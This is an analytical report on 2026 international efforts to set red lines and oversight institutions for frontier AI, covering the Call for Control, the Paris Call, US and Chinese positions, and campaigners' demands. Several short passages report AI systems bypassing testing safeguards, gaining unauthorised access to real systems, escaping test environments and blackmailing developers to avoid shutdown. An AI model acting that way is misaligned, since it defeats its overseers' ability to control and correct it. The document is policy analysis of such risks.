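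The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July. The organisers had hoped for an outcome document that set out red lines, but the Assembly had provided only for a summary by the co-chairs, which does not commit governments to anything.

In July 2025 China proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI and align national rules. None of these tasks requires inspectors. Governments could conceivably use the organisation for talks on red lines, but the US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese-led body judge American companies.

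### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human-rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. He asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Including supply chains is useful because it brings in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But Türk speaks for his office and not for states, so his appeal has about the same legal weight as an open letter.

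Two weeks later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a text that serving leaders did sign. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signers from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They wrote that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests:

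- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

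The last request is the closest that any group of states came in 2026 to the institution the campaigns want. But "explore" commits the signers to very little. If a developer's model crossed one of these thresholds, the developer would have broken no rule, and governments would only hold a meeting about it. The first request asks companies for mandatory testing, though only governments can make testing mandatory.

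The text is not binding, defines no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it at launch.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word, according to Asianet News' *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days earlier he had called "runaway artificial intelligence" one of three existential threats. His support gives the idea prominence, but only member states can authorise negotiations, and his term expired at the end of the year.

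### The American position

On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His administration has preferred arrangements with companies and directly with China.

The White House accord of 29 September, in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, belongs to the first kind. It is voluntary and involves no other government, so it meets none of the four tests.

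The US dialogue with China may be more important, because a lasting limit on training would need both countries. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and regular talks on superintelligence, according to Axios. Beijing calls them simply an AI dialogue. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the Washington–Moscow hotline was meant to do after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but it does not limit what either side builds.

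The United States accepts some multinational commitments on AI. On 16 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. They promised to protect the sensitive technologies, supply chains and infrastructure behind AI, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). The Emirates had also signed the Call for Control, and could easily sign both because neither text limits what anyone may develop.

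### The Paris Call

France used its G7 presidency to keep AI on the agenda. The group's leaders discussed AI regulation and security at Évian in June, according to dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron convened another meeting, with about fifty participants. They included the US Treasury secretary, the leaders of Britain and Japan, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

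The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies among the initial signers. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

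The signers went into more detail than those of the September call. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers would let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and set up ways to interrupt the models. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

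Several of these promises resemble campaign demands, but none is a prohibition. Developers must be able to stop their models, but they have not ruled out building any model. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

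Twenty countries were willing to explore an institution in September, but only six accepted detailed commitments in November. Five of those six had already signed the Call for Control. Comparing September with November is a little unfair, because far fewer governments attended the Paris meeting and others can still sign. Support for an autonomous weapons treaty also shrank as the proposals became more specific.

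The Children First Declaration, a narrower text, may come closer to a single red line. The Emirates signed it at the Paris Peace Forum the same week, and it is meant to protect minors from untested AI models, according to The National. The Global Call's website gives children's safety as one of its examples. But if the declaration only asks for testing, it regulates these models without banning them.

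### The verdict on the deadline

| Event in 2026 | Participants | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| India summit declaration (February) | More than 80 countries | Political agreement without red lines |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN member states | Scientific advice and discussion |
| Call for Control (21 September) | 20 countries and the European Commission | Request to explore an institution able to verify |
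| US–China dialogue (September) | United States and China | Talks without a known negotiating mandate |
| White House accord (29 September) | US government and six companies | Company promises |
| Paris Call (9 November) | At least six countries and ten companies | Political agreement on evaluation and incident reports |
| San Francisco Declaration (16 November) | Ten countries | Political agreement on protecting AI technology |

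Governments missed the deadline for the main demand. By mid-November nobody was negotiating a treaty on frontier AI, and none of the broad declarations names a use or behaviour that all its signers will forbid. The organisers' timetable had already failed at its first step, because no red lines came out of New Delhi for delegates in Geneva to extend or the General Assembly to welcome.

Governments could still have taken the smaller step before the end of the year. On 23 November Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. One day was too short to negotiate a treaty, but leaders could have named red lines or launched talks. The General Assembly could also have invited negotiations in December. Unless one of these things happened, governments missed the smaller target as well.

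### Influence and coincidence

The official texts contain little direct evidence of the campaigns' influence. The Call for Control does not cite an open letter or a campaign, although its signers welcome unnamed "recently launched initiatives". They wrote about capability thresholds, a term companies already used in their safety frameworks, rather than red lines.

Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns raised by representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text also refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in. Both are good explanations for the initiative that do not involve the campaigns.

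Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the organisers of both the 2023 treaty letter and the Global Call had done. But OpenAI's leaders had proposed a similar agency in May 2023, and Guterres had supported the idea that June, months before the treaty letter appeared. The comparison is therefore not evidence of who influenced Støre.

Türk's wording is closer to the Global Call's, since he asked for international red lines by name. But European rights groups had been demanding red lines for AI since at least 2021, and his own office had called for bans that year. His examples also differed from those on the campaign's list. He described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Both behaviours had occurred in tests.

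Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address on 22 September, according to Aguirre. This is the clearest case of borrowed campaign wording, but Guterres probably took the word "pacing" from a debate that company staff had started, not from the groups that want a treaty. *Pacing the Frontier* had come out eight weeks before the speech, and Dario Amodei had published his essay on pacing ten days before it.

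Campaigners had the most direct access in Paris. LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI and AI Safety Connect signed the Paris Call, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report. SaferAI's co-founder Siméon Campos had helped to organise the 2023 treaty letter, and AI Safety Connect had signed the Global Call. The red lines campaign had also held a workshop at a Paris conference with an official G7 label.

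France named AI safety as a G7 priority in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted that decision. Lobbying by French campaigners may have helped, but France had also hosted the previous year's AI summit and had its own reasons to lead. Although campaigners were present, they did not secure a red line.

The timing suggests that incidents mattered more than campaigning. The Global Call's organisers engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries in the ten months between its launch and the break-in, but no group of states adopted red lines in that time. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, 20 countries had signed the Call for Control. The campaigns probably helped by making ideas such as outside inspection familiar before leaders needed them, though this is hard to prove.

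The campaign's account of its momentum warrants some caution. Its website says that leaders including China's premier, Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have supported binding international guardrails since the launch. Francis did call for a binding treaty on AI, but in his peace message for 2024, and he died in April 2025, five months before the launch. Support from Vance would also be hard to reconcile with his government's position.

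### What campaigners wanted instead

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the leaders' statements at the UN "inspiring" but wanted every country to act immediately. His demands were:

- licences that oblige companies to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable, before both development and release
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for their executives
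- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself
- the exclusion from national markets of companies that fail to meet basic safety requirements

The institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call for Control on 28 September by asking for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement at once.

AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, was more critical. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and thought prison sentences or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

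Aguirre's and Spielkamp's measures do not have to wait for a treaty. Their weakness is that the US government would have to use them against its own leading companies, which it has shown little interest in doing. The EU can act without the US, and few companies would want to lose access to its market of 450 million people. But excluding a company's products from that market would not stop the company from using a dangerous model for its own research in California.
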